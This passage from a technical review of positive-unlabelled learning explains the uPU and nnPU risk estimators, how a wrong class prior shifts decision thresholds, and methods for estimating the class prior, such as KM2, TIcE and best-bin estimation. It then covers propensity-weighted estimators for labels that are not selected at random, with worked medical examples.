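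This was an easy test because the label frequency was 87.6% and only 7% of the unlabelled records were positive, so treating them all as negative would have been nearly right. The classes also overlapped little, so the estimates of c were within 0.15% of the true value.

### A risk formula without negatives

Elkan and Noto's approach requires accurate probabilities. A later approach estimates the classifier's error rate directly and trains the classifier to minimise it. Suppose 40% of a population is ill, and a classifier flags 75% of a sample of diagnosed patients and 42% of a random unlabelled sample. The ill people it flags make up 0.4 × 75% = 30% of the population, so the remaining 12 percentage points must be false alarms. The ill people it misses make up 0.4 × 25% = 10% of the population, so its error rate is 12% + 10% = 22%. This calculation needs the class prior but no labelled negatives.

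The same subtraction works for any loss. Let g be the classifier's score for an example, with a positive score meaning that it flags the example. Let ℓ(g) be the loss if the example is positive and ℓ(−g) the loss if it is negative. E₊, E₋ and Eᵤ are averages over the positives, the negatives and the unlabelled examples. The risk is

R = π E₊[ℓ(g)] + (1 − π) E₋[ℓ(−g)]

The unlabelled examples are a mixture of positives and negatives, so treating them all as negative gives a loss of

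Eᵤ[ℓ(−g)] = π E₊[ℓ(−g)] + (1 − π) E₋[ℓ(−g)]

The last term is the one that the risk needs. The negatives' loss therefore equals the unlabelled loss minus π times the loss on positives treated as negatives, and

R = π E₊[ℓ(g)] + Eᵤ[ℓ(−g)] − π E₊[ℓ(−g)]

Replacing each average with an average over the training sample gives the unbiased PU estimator, uPU. "Unbiased" means that the estimates for a given classifier average to the true risk over many samples. The formula assumes SCAR because it uses the labelled positives to represent all positives. It also assumes two-sample data, and Wang and colleagues show that it is biased in the one-sample setting.

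Researchers arrived at this formula in two steps. In 2014, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, used losses for which ℓ(g) and ℓ(−g) add up to 1. The formula then shortens to

R = 2π E₊[ℓ(g)] + Eᵤ[ℓ(−g)] − π

Software that allows different loss weights for the two classes can minimise this objective by training on labelled positives against unlabelled examples, with the positives' average loss multiplied by 2π.

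The short formula fails when ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) is not constant. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, leaves an extra penalty of π E₊[ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g)], which grows when the classifier gives positives high scores. With images of handwritten zeros as positives, sevens as negatives and π = 0.9, the hinge loss produced a classifier that labelled every image as a zero, with an error rate of 9.92%. The ramp loss, for which the sum is always 1, gave an error rate of 1.78%.

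Losses that add up to 1 are never convex, so training can stop at a solution that is not the best one. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), which followed *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, removes this problem by using different losses for the positive and the unlabelled examples. If ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g) = −g, the two terms for the positives combine into −π times their average score, and the whole objective is convex for a linear classifier. The logistic loss has this property, as does the double hinge loss proposed in the 2015 paper, which was as accurate as the ramp loss and took much less computation.

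Learning without negatives can even beat learning with a few of them. *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (2016) compares upper bounds on the error of the two approaches. Let n₊, n₋ and nᵤ be the numbers of labelled positives, labelled negatives and unlabelled examples. The bound for PU learning is lower if

π/√n₊ + 1/√nᵤ < (1 − π)/√n₋

With equal classes, 100 labelled positives, 50 labelled negatives and 59,900 unlabelled examples, the left side is 0.054 and the right side is 0.071. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits with these sample sizes, and the classifier trained without negatives did better.

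### Estimated risks below zero

A linear classifier has little capacity to overfit its training data. When Kiryo and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network with about 500 times as many parameters as there were labelled examples, the estimated risk fell below zero while the risk on test data rose.

A true risk cannot be negative, but the uPU estimate can, because it subtracts an average over one sample from an average over another. Suppose a network memorises its training data, giving every labelled positive a very high score and every unlabelled example a very low one. With a loss between 0 and 1, the losses on the positives and the unlabelled examples are both 0, and the subtracted term is π, so the estimated risk is −π. If 40% of the population is ill, the estimate is −40%, even though the network may classify all new patients as healthy and get 40% of them wrong. With a loss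 that has no upper limit, such as the logistic loss, the estimate can fall indefinitely, and training will keep pushing it down.

The negatives' loss is the part that goes wrong. Its true value is at least zero, so Kiryo and colleagues do not let the estimate go lower:

R = π E₊[ℓ(g)] + max{0, Eᵤ[ℓ(−g)] − π E₊[ℓ(−g)]}

This is the non-negative PU estimator, nnPU. When training a neural network, the algorithm checks the second term on each small batch of examples. If the term is above zero (or a small negative tolerance), the algorithm takes an ordinary training step. Otherwise, it takes a step that increases the term, which partly undoes the memorisation.

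Taking the maximum makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows. For example, if the true value of the second term is 0.1 for a particular classifier, π is 0.4, and there are 100 labelled positives and 50,000 unlabelled examples, a bound of the type that Kiryo and colleagues prove limits the chance of a negative estimate to about four in a million. This figure applies to a classifier chosen before seeing the data, and it does not carry over to a trained network because training searches for parameters that make the estimate small.

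Kiryo and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, using deep networks, 1,000 labelled positives and the whole training set as unlabelled data. uPU overfitted on all four and nnPU did not. nnPU also beat a network trained on labelled positives and negatives on three datasets and matched it on the fourth. That network had few labelled negatives, about 560 for the CIFAR-10 photographs and 270 for the digits, because Kiryo and colleagues chose these numbers so that nnPU might win.

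Both estimators still serve as starting points. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) introduces a non-negative estimator for data in which positives are rare and some are hard to tell from negatives. In a 2017 talk, *Recent Advances on Positive-Unlabeled (PU) Learning*, Niu, who worked on both estimators, recommended uPU for simple models and small datasets and nnPU for complex models and large datasets. If neither works, he suggested labelling some negatives to check whether ordinary training works. If it does, the remedy is more labelled positives when π/√n₊ is larger than (1 − π)/√n₋, and more unlabelled examples when it is smaller.

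### The effect of a wrong class prior

Both estimators need π, and in practice they get an estimate π̂. It enters the uPU formula in two places, both of which multiply an average over the positives:

R̂ = π̂ E₊[ℓ(g)] + Eᵤ[ℓ(−g)] − π̂ E₊[ℓ(−g)]

Subtracting the true risk leaves

R̂ − R = (π̂ − π) E₊[ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)]

When the classifier gives a positive example a high score, ℓ(g) is small and ℓ(−g) is large, so the difference in the brackets is negative. If π̂ is too high, the estimated risk therefore falls as the positives' scores rise, and training pushes the classifier to flag more examples; a π̂ that is too low has the opposite effect. In the example with a 75% hit rate and a true error rate of 22%, the mean difference is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so using π̂ = 0.5 instead of 0.4 gives an estimated error rate of 22% − 0.1 × 0.5 = 17%.

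It is possible to work out exactly how far the classifier moves. For examples with features x, leaving them unflagged adds π̂ p₊(x) to the estimated error rate, and flagging them adds p(x) − π̂ p₊(x). Flagging is better if 2π̂ p₊(x) > p(x). Since the posterior is π p₊(x) / p(x), this is the same as

posterior > π / (2π̂)

With the correct class prior, the threshold is one half. The logistic loss gives the same threshold if the model is flexible enough. It is also the threshold from Elkan and Noto's method with a wrong c. In one-sample data, the number of labels fixes the product of π and c, so overestimating π by 20% means underestimating c by the same factor.

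The table gives the thresholds that result from errors of five percentage points in π̂.

| True π | π̂ five points too low | π̂ five points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 50% | 56% | 45% |
| 10% | 100% (flags nobody) | 33% |

The same error does far more harm when positives are rare. In 2014, du Plessis and colleagues reached this conclusion with a different argument, showing that training with π̂ is equivalent to ordinary training on a population with an "effective" class prior of (2π̂ − π) / (2π̂ − 2π + 1). If π̂ is half the true value or less, the effective class prior is zero or negative and learning fails. In the bell-curve example with 10% positives, the best possible error rate is 7.0%. An estimate of 15% raises it to 7.6%, and an estimate of 5% raises it to 10% because the classifier misses every positive.

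Kiryo and colleagues tested how nnPU performs when the class prior is wrong. They multiplied the true prior by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and averaged the test risk over ten random samples for each.

| Data | True π | Range of π̂ | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (even or odd digits) | 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.59 | True π best, and low values worse than high ones |
| epsilon (two-class benchmark) | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.55 best, with 0.50 and 0.60 close behind |
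| 20News (online discussions) | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.53 | 0.48 best, then 0.44, then 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 (vehicles or animals) | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.48 best, with 0.40 and 0.44 about equal |

The true class prior was the best choice on only one of the four datasets. Kiryo and colleagues think that a higher π̂ helped because it takes nnPU further from uPU, which overfitted badly on all four. On this explanation, an overestimate moves the threshold in the wrong direction but also limits memorisation. The threshold formula may also explain part of the asymmetry, since π̂ = 0.8π moves the threshold up to 62.5% and π̂ = 1.2π moves it down only to 41.7%. The experiment does not show that overestimates are safe in general, because the classes were all roughly balanced and no estimate was wrong by more than 20%.

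*A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that trying several values of π̂ and keeping the one with the lowest estimated risk doesn't work. With π̂ = 1 and a classifier that flags everything, both terms of the nnPU formula are zero, so this useless combination always has the lowest possible estimated risk, even on held-out positive and unlabelled data. Without labelled negatives, π̂ has to come from outside knowledge, such as a health survey, or from the separate estimators that researchers have developed since 2010.

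### How much data PU learning needs

Most earlier guarantees for PU learning assumed that the learner knew π. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, worked out what is possible without it. What is possible depends on whether the classifiers that the method can choose from include a perfect one.

If one does, SCAR is enough and the learner does not need to know π. Among the classifiers that flag every labelled positive, it picks the one that flags the fewest unlabelled examples. To reach an error rate of ε, it needs a number of positive and unlabelled examples roughly proportional to d/ε, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. A 2002 paper proved that this many are enough, and Mansouri and Ben-David later proved that the number of positives cannot be much smaller.

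If every available classifier makes some errors, the learner can only aim to come within ε of the best one. When it knows π, it needs about d/ε² examples of each kind, so halving ε quadruples the data needed instead of doubling it. When it doesn't know π, no amount of data is enough. For example, if all patients have exactly the same symptoms and either 10% or 90% of them are ill, the labelled positives and the unlabelled examples look the same in both cases. Whatever the learner decides, it misclassifies 90% of patients in one of the two cases, while the best classifier misclassifies only 10%.

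The error can therefore be nine times the best possible error. In general, the factor is the larger class's share divided by the smaller class's share. Mansouri and Ben-David also proved that a simple method never does much worse than this. The method minimises the sum of the share of unlabelled examples that the classifier classifies as positive and the share of labelled positives that it misses, which is equivalent to using uPU with π̂ = 0.5.

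A rough estimate of π gives a better guarantee. With enough data, the error is at most 1.4 times the best possible if the estimate is 20% too high, and at most 1.67 times if it is 20% too low. These are worst cases, and as in Kiryo and colleagues' results, underestimates do more harm.

### In-context PU learning

All the methods so far train a new classifier for each dataset. Liu and colleagues trained a single model, PUICL, that classifies new PU datasets without further training. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, but has only 1.23 million parameters. The user gives it the labelled positives and the unlabelled examples as one table, and it returns a probability for each unlabelled example. Learning from examples in the input without changing the model's parameters is called in-context learning.

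Liu and colleagues trained PUICL only on artificial data. For each dataset, a randomly generated neural network produced features and a hidden score, and the score's rank determined each example's class. They kept a set of labelled positives, hid the classes of the unlabelled examples and trained PUICL to predict those classes. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 48 datasets each, or about 4.8 million datasets. By the end, negatives made up between 10% and 90% of each unlabelled set.

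To handle PU data, PUICL represents missing labels with a separate learned marker. Similar models for ordinary tables fill them in with the average of the known labels, but in PU data every known label is positive, so this would mark all the unlabelled examples as positive. PUICL also lets the unlabelled examples influence each other's predictions, because their overall distribution carries information about the classes.

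On 20 datasets made from real tables, PUICL had an average AUC of 0.882. The best of four other methods, which compares how common each example is among the labelled positives with how common it is in the unlabelled set, averaged 0.841. PUICL's average accuracy was 80.2%, against 78.6% for the next best. The method from *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, which trains without a class prior, had the lowest average AUC, 0.752, and scored exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, on three datasets.

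Neither uPU nor nnPU was among the four methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether PUICL beats them. The unlabelled sets in the test tasks were meant to have equal numbers of positives and negatives, so performance with rare positives is unknown. PUICL does not need π as an input, but Mansouri and Ben-David's impossibility result applies to every learner, so where the data do not determine π, PUICL's predictions must depend on the artificial data it was trained on. It also gives no estimate of π, which makes it hard to set a threshold when false positives and false negatives are not equally serious. The artificial datasets all follow SCAR, and Liu and colleagues warn that PUICL, like other methods based on that assumption, can go wrong when a positive's chance of being labelled depends on its features.

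## Estimating the class prior from positive and unlabelled data (from 2010)

uPU and nnPU need the class prior as an input, and Elkan and Noto's average estimates it correctly only if the two classes don't overlap. Since 2010, researchers have developed estimators that work under weaker conditions, though these still assume SCAR.

### Why the data fit more than one class prior

Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients are ill. The same data would also fit 300 ill patients and 700 healthy ones, if 100 of the healthy had the same mix of symptoms as ill people. Nobody has labelled any healthy patients, so nothing in the data rules this out. In general, for any δ between 0 and π,

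p(x) = (π − δ) p₊(x) + (1 − π + δ) q(x)

where q(x) = [(1 − π) p₋(x) + δ p₊(x)] / (1 − π + δ). This decomposition appears in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013). Since q is a valid distribution, it could be the distribution of the negatives. Even π = 0 fits, with every patient healthy.

The data set an upper limit on the class prior π. Suppose a certain set of symptoms occurs in 30% of labelled positives and 12% of unlabelled examples. Positives with these symptoms make up 0.3π of the population, and only 12% of the population has the symptoms, so π is at most 0.4. This assumes the unlabelled examples are a sample of the whole population. With one-sample data, the labelled examples have to be combined with the unlabelled ones before estimating how common the symptoms are in the population.

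Every region (any set of possible feature values) gives a limit of this kind, and the smallest one is the tightest. Blanchard, Lee and Scott proposed an assumption in 2010 under which the smallest limit equals π. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, restate it. The negative distribution is irreducible if it is not a mixture that contains the positive distribution. In symbols, there is no γ > 0 and no distribution q for which

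p₋(x) = γ p₊(x) + (1 − γ) q(x)

Let P(S), P₊(S) and P₋(S) be the shares of the population, of the positives and of the negatives that lie in a region S. Then

P(S) / P₊(S) = π + (1 − π) × P₋(S) / P₊(S)

Under irreducibility, the last ratio gets arbitrarily close to zero in some regions, so π is the infimum of P(S) / P₊(S) over all regions S that contain positives. Irreducibility holds exactly when some examples have a posterior probability of being positive that is 1 or arbitrarily close to it.

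Irreducibility can hold even if the classes overlap everywhere. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the positives' curve is at least as wide as the negatives'. In the earlier bell-curve example with 10% positives, the region above x = 0 gives a limit of 27%, the region above 1 gives 14%, and the region above 2 gives 10.8%. But the last region contains only 16% of the positives, so a small sample has few examples there.

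The smallest ratio in a sample is also unreliable. A region drawn tightly around a few labelled patients may contain no unlabelled examples, and its ratio of zero would imply that nobody is ill. Blanchard, Lee and Scott added corrections for sampling error, but according to Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, the corrected estimator cannot be computed in practice. A later version that searches only simple regions, such as balls, needs about N^d steps for N examples with d features, which is about 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 examples with ten features.

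Under irreducibility alone, an estimate may also approach π arbitrarily slowly as the data grow. The stronger anchor set condition requires a region that contains some positives and no negatives. Scott showed in 2015 that under this condition the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample.

### Subtracting the positives (KM2)

Ramaswamy and colleagues' method avoids searching over regions. For each candidate value π̂, it subtracts that share of positives from the population, which should leave the negatives:

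[p(x) − π̂ p₊(x)] / (1 − π̂)

If π̂ is too high, the remainder is negative somewhere. With π̂ = 0.5, the region in the example would hold (12% − 15%) / 0.5 = −6% of the negatives, which is impossible.

The method measures how far the remainder is from any possible distribution. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two examples. Averaging the kernel over a sample turns the sample into a single point in an abstract space, and the distance between two points shows how much two distributions differ. The procedure is as follows:

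1. Turn the labelled positives and the unlabelled examples into points.
2. For a candidate π̂, compute the point for the remainder.
3. Find its distance to the nearest point that a real distribution over the sampled examples could produce.
4. Search for the value of π̂ at which this distance starts to rise steeply.

With unlimited data, the distance is zero up to the true π and then rises. With a finite sample it rises slightly before that, so the method estimates π as the point where the slope crosses a threshold. The distance is a convex function of 1/(1 − π̂), so its slope never falls and a binary search can find this point. The method cannot return an estimate above 0.9, the upper limit of the search.

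Ramaswamy and colleagues tested two thresholds. KM1 uses one over the square root of the smaller sample size. KM2 uses 80% of the slope at the start of the curve plus 20% of its final slope. On six standard datasets with 400 to 3,200 examples, the two versions were at least as accurate as three earlier methods, except on the mushroom dataset.

### Finding groups with many labels (TIcE)

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data*, instead estimate the label frequency c, using one-sample data. A group's labelled share can't exceed c, and neither can a single example's label probability. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are labelled, including 40 in a group of 80. Then c is at least 40/80 = 50%, and π is at most 10% / 50% = 20%. This is the same limit as before, since the group holds 8% of all patients and 40% of the labelled ones, and 8% / 40% = 20%.

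Their method, TIcE, looks for such groups with a decision tree, which splits the data repeatedly by one feature at a time:

1. Divide the data into five parts. Use one part to grow a tree whose splits favour groups with many labels.
2. In the other four parts, compute the labelled share of each group and subtract a margin for sampling error.
3. Take the highest result as the estimate of c.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the five estimates.
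5. Run everything again, using the first estimate of c to calculate a tighter margin.

Step 2 uses separate data because a group chosen for its many labels probably has more of them than expected by chance. The margin shrinks as the group grows. With a large dataset and c = 50%, it is about 10 percentage points for a group of 1,000 and 3 points for a group of 10,000. Subtracting the margin lowers the estimate of c and raises the estimate of π, while taking the highest of many results does the opposite.

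Bekker and Davis compared eight estimators on 11 datasets, with label frequencies from 10% to 90%. TIcE had the lowest average error in π, at 0.09 (standard deviation 0.06), followed by KM2 at 0.10 (standard deviation 0.13). KM2 was usually more accurate than TIcE, but with few labels its estimates moved towards 0.5 and some errors were large. Elkan and Noto's average had an error of 0.27. The penalised method from *Class-Prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, which aims to cancel the error caused by having no negatives, had an error of 0.37. TIcE took 0.76 milliseconds per example and KM2 took 47, even though KM2 used at most 2,000 examples at a time.

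### Using a classifier's highest scores (best-bin estimation)

Kernels and decision trees work poorly on images, where single features (pixels) carry little information. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021), Garg, Wu and colleagues first train a classifier to separate labelled positives from unlabelled examples, which reduces each example to one score. The only regions to compare are then "top bins", the sets of examples that score above some threshold. For each threshold, their method, best-bin estimation, divides the share of held-out unlabelled examples above it by the share of held-out positives above it.

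Choosing the smallest ratio would again favour tiny bins, so the method picks the bin whose ratio has the lowest upper confidence limit. The table shows three thresholds, with 10,000 held-out examples of each kind and a 90% confidence level.

| Positives above threshold | Unlabelled examples above threshold | Ratio | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 12% | 0.40 | 0.49 |
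| 5% | 1.8% | 0.36 | 0.90 |

The method chooses the second bin and returns its ratio, 0.40. Garg and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if some top bin contains a fixed share of the positives and no negatives. The classifier's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

A large network can spoil the top bin by memorising the unlabelled positives and giving them low scores. TEDⁿ (Transform-Estimate-Discard) combines the estimate with training to prevent this. It first trains the network for 100 passes to separate labelled from unlabelled examples. Before each later pass, it estimates π on held-out data, discards the highest-scoring fraction π of the unlabelled training examples, and trains on the rest as negatives. The initial passes are needed because early estimates of π are often near 1, and using them would discard nearly all the unlabelled examples.

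The table shows the absolute errors in π that Garg and colleagues report. The true value was 0.5 throughout.

| Task | Network | TEDⁿ | Best-bin alone | KM2 | TIcE | Elkan and Noto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes against five | ResNet-18 | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.168 | 0.251 | 0.192 |
| The same task | Simple fully connected network | 0.225 | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.251 | 0.372 |
| CIFAR-10, dogs against cats | ResNet-18 | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.331 | 0.286 | 0.226 |
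| MNIST, digits 0–4 against 5–9 | Simple fully connected network | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | Simple fully connected network | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.028 |
| IMDb film reviews | BERT | 0.008 | 0.011 | – | – | 0.120 |

KM2 and TIcE don't use the network. They worked on images that a standard method had compressed to 50 features. Garg and colleagues used true labels to choose the stopping point for best-bin estimation on its own and for Elkan and Noto's method, which makes both methods look better than they are.

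TEDⁿ has the lowest error in every row except the second, where the network is poorly suited to photographs and even KM2 does better. The method therefore needs a good classifier. With ResNet-18, TEDⁿ also produced a more accurate classifier on the first task without knowing π (82.7%) than nnPU did with the true value (77.2%). The table does not show how the methods perform when positives are rare.

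### Overlapping classes make the estimates too high

If irreducibility fails, all these methods estimate the largest share of positives that fits the data. This is

π + (1 − π) β

where β is the largest share of the negative distribution that could be a copy of the positive one. With β = 0.1, a true class prior of 90% becomes 91%, but one of 10% becomes 19%. Zhu and colleagues also show that the result equals π divided by the highest posterior in the population. If no patient's symptoms make the disease more than 80% certain, the estimate is a quarter too high.

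They describe three cases in which this happens. Background radiation covers all the energies that a radioactive source emits, so no reading is certain to come from the source. No list of facts about a customer makes a purchase certain. When the aim is to estimate how many people report a condition, and some people who have it don't report it whatever their combination of features, no combination makes a report certain.

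In one of the paper's tests, the positives follow a bell curve centred on 0, and most negatives follow one centred on 3 that is twice as wide. Negatives are therefore relatively common on both sides of the positives, and β is about 0.09. Even with unlimited data, the estimate for a true class prior of 10% would be 18%.

Zhu and colleagues ran four estimators, including KM2's family and TIcE, on ten setups that violated irreducibility. The average estimate was too high in 37 of the 40 combinations of estimator and setup. Sampling error and a poor classifier can still make a particular estimate too low.

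### Estimating without irreducibility

Nobody can check irreducibility on PU data, because it is a property of the negatives and there is no sample of them. In *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) try to reduce the bias without checking whether irreducibility holds. The final version of their method, published in 2022, copies the 10% of unlabelled examples that most resemble the labelled positives into the positive sample, then runs an ordinary estimator. On nine real datasets, this lowered the average errors of five estimators by 0.006 to 0.025. KM2's error fell from 0.117 to 0.111.

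In theory, the method moves some of the negatives into the positive class, but the practical version copies unlabelled examples of either class. Zhu and colleagues prove that this always lowers the limit. In the example region, copying the 12% of unlabelled examples that fall there into the positive sample raises the region's share of that sample from 30% to (30 + 12) / 112 = 37.5%, so the limit falls from 0.4 to 12 / 37.5 = 0.32. If the region contained only positives, 0.4 was correct and 0.32 is too low.

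Zhu and colleagues' own method uses extra knowledge about the posterior. Suppose a doctor examines the unlabelled patients in the example region and finds that 75% are ill. The region contains 12% of the population, so 9% of the population is both ill and in the region. Since the region holds 30% of all ill people, π is 0.09/0.3 = 0.3. The method gets this result by randomly discarding a quarter of the region's unlabelled examples, running any standard estimator with all the remaining unlabelled examples, and multiplying the estimate by the fraction of unlabelled examples kept. If the doctor can say only that at most 90% are ill, the same procedure gives 0.36, which is closer to the true value than the uncorrected 0.4. Using an upper bound on the posterior never makes the bias worse.

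This method reduced the average error in 38 of the 40 combinations above, while Yao and colleagues' method reduced it in 18. The comparison favours the first method because it used extra information. For the radiation data, Zhu and colleagues took this information from known techniques for estimating the background. For most PU datasets, nobody has a reliable bound on the posterior.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces irreducibility with an assumption about how features relate to each other. Suppose two symptoms are independent among healthy people, with each occurring in 20% of them and both in 4%. Among ill people, each occurs in 80% and both in 70%. If 25% of the population is ill, each symptom occurs in 35% of the population and both occur in 20.5%. This is more than the 12.3% that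 independence would give, because illness makes both symptoms more common.

Subtracting the correct share of ill people removes this link. After subtracting a share π̂, the symptoms are independent in the remainder if

(0.205 − 0.7π̂)(1 − π̂) = (0.35 − 0.8π̂)²

The solutions are 0.25 and 5.5, and only 0.25 is a possible share. Methods that rely on irreducibility would return 0.205 / 0.7, or about 0.29, because some healthy people have both symptoms.

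Hirose and colleagues tested this idea on one artificial and three real datasets, with 2,000 labelled positives and 2,000 unlabelled examples. They moved 20% of the positives into the negative class to break irreducibility, and resampled the features so the independence assumption held exactly. The table gives the average absolute error for their method, KM2, Elkan and Noto's method, and DEDPUL, a 2019 method that works on classifier scores.

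| Method | Gaussian | Shuttle | Wine | Dry Bean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 0.013 | 0.053 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| KM2 | 0.027 | 0.152 | 0.129 | 0.029 |
| DEDPUL | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.077 | 0.074 |
| Elkan and Noto | 0.063 | 0.075 | 0.110 | 0.107 |

These conditions suited the new method. In a second experiment, Hirose and colleagues left the features unchanged and looked for pairs that were independent among the negatives. They found 88 or 86 pairs in breast cancer data but only two or four in the Dry Bean data, depending on which class they treated as negative. The average errors were between 0.018 and 0.050. However, they used labelled negatives, which PU data lack, to find the pairs.

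They also developed a test of independence that needs only two unlabelled samples with different class proportions. In simulations with 500 examples in each sample, it detected a weak dependence (a correlation of 0.2) 57% of the time, rising to 99% with 2,000 examples in each. It rejected true independence in about 4% of runs. The test needs features with more than two values, because with two yes-or-no symptoms the method chooses π̂ to make them independent, which leaves no evidence for checking the assumption. Testing many pairs also produces false positives, and Hirose and colleagues leave the search for suitable pairs in data with many features to future work.

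Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, extend the approach to more than two classes. Their method needs at least as many unlabelled samples as classes, with different class proportions across the samples, and each class must have a pair of features that are independent within it. The method looks for weighted combinations of the samples, with negative weights allowed, in which such a pair becomes independent. Under further conditions on how the classes differ, each of these combinations matches the distribution of one class. Held-out data can be used to check whether the pair is still independent in each combination.

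## Labelled positives that are not a random sample (from 2018)

KM2, TIcE, uPU and nnPU all assume SCAR. A list of diagnosed patients rarely meets that assumption, because people with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor. Collecting more data does not make the labelled positives representative.

### Mild and severe cases

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, 100 with mild symptoms and 100 with severe ones. Doctors have diagnosed 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones. Some healthy people have similar symptoms.

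| Symptoms | Ill | Healthy | Diagnosed | Ill, estimated under SCAR | Ill, estimated with separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Severe | 100 | 10 | 80 | 160 | 100 |
| None | 0 | 730 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of the ill patients have a diagnosis, so c is 0.5, and under SCAR each diagnosis gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. This gives 40 mild cases and 160 severe ones. The total of 200 is correct, but the true numbers are 100 and 100. Weighting each mild diagnosis by 1/0.2 = 5 and each severe one by 1/0.8 = 1.25 recovers them.

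With the wrong mix, the classifier assumes that 40 of the 160 people with mild symptoms are ill. This gives a posterior of 25%, so it calls all of them healthy. It misses 100 ill patients and wrongly flags the 10 healthy people with severe symptoms, for a total of 110 errors. The true posterior for mild symptoms is 62.5%, and flagging both groups would make only 70 errors.

The SCAR figures are also impossible, since they put 160 ill people in a group of 110. An estimator of the class prior would avoid this contradiction by raising c to the highest labelled share in any group, which is 80/110 or 72.7%. This gives a class prior of 10% / 72.7%, or about 13.8%, instead of 20%. These estimators give a class prior that is too high when irreducibility fails, but biased labels can make their estimate too low.

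### Weighting by the propensity score

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, turned this reweighting into a risk estimator. A diagnosed patient whose propensity score is 0.2 stands for five ill patients. On average, four of them are in the unlabelled set, where training counts them as negatives. The estimator therefore gives the labelled example a weight of 5 as a positive and a weight of −4 as a negative, which cancels the four. In general the weights are 1/e and 1 − 1/e. With n examples in all,

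R̂ = (1/n) × { Σ over labelled [ℓ(g)/e + (1 − 1/e) ℓ(−g)] + Σ over unlabelled ℓ(−g) }

To see that this is unbiased, take one positive example. With probability e it has a label and contributes the bracket, and otherwise it contributes ℓ(−g). Its average contribution is

e × [ℓ(g)/e + (1 − 1/e) ℓ(−g)] + (1 − e) ℓ(−g) = ℓ(g)

This is the correct loss for a positive. A negative is never labelled, so it always contributes ℓ(−g), which is also correct. If e is the same for every positive, the formula reduces to uPU with the labelled examples returned to the unlabelled set. As with uPU, the formula's value can fall below zero.

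Large weights make the estimate noisy. In the example, the weighted count has a standard deviation of 20 for mild cases and 5 for severe cases. Bekker and colleagues give a bound on this noise that depends only on the largest possible loss and on n. It is too optimistic because their proof omits the factor 1/e from the amount a single label can change the sum. Suppose 100 patients are all ill, each has a 2% chance of a diagnosis, and a classifier flags none of them. The true error rate is 100%, and the estimate is 50% times the number of diagnoses. According to the bound, the estimate is within 14 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. But it is that close only if exactly two patients have a diagnosis, which happens 27% of the time.

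A wrong propensity score ê causes a bias even with unlimited data. Bekker and colleagues show that the true risk minus the average estimate is

(1/n) × Σ over positives (1 − e/ê) [ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)]

Only the positives' propensity scores matter. An ê that is too high can at most make a group of positives disappear from the estimate, while an ê close to zero can multiply the group many times over. Minimising the estimated error rate means flagging an example when

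posterior > ê / (2e)

Unlike a wrong class prior, which shifts the threshold equally for everyone, a wrong propensity score shifts it by different amounts for different people. Under SCAR with c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/1.6, or 31%, for severe symptoms and 0.5/0.4, or 125%, for mild symptoms, so the classifier never flags a mild case.

### Two explanations for a missing label

A hospital seldom knows e(x). The data show only the share of people with given features who have a label, which is the product of the posterior and the propensity score:

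Pr(labelled | x) = Pr(positive | x) × e(x)

In the example, 12.5% of people with mild symptoms have a diagnosis. As with π and c for a whole population, any two factors whose product is 12.5% fit the data, from 12.5% × 100% to 100% × 12.5%. The true factors are 62.5% and 20%.

Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity score depends on only some of the features, which they call propensity attributes. Suppose the chance of a diagnosis depends only on whether a patient lives in the city or the countryside. SCAR then holds within each area, so the methods for estimating c can be applied to each separately. If 80% of city patients with unmistakable symptoms have a diagnosis and 20% of those in the countryside do, the propensity scores are 0.8 and 0.2. When the chance depends on severity, this works only if some other feature, such as a blood test, makes the illness certain for some of the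 mild cases.

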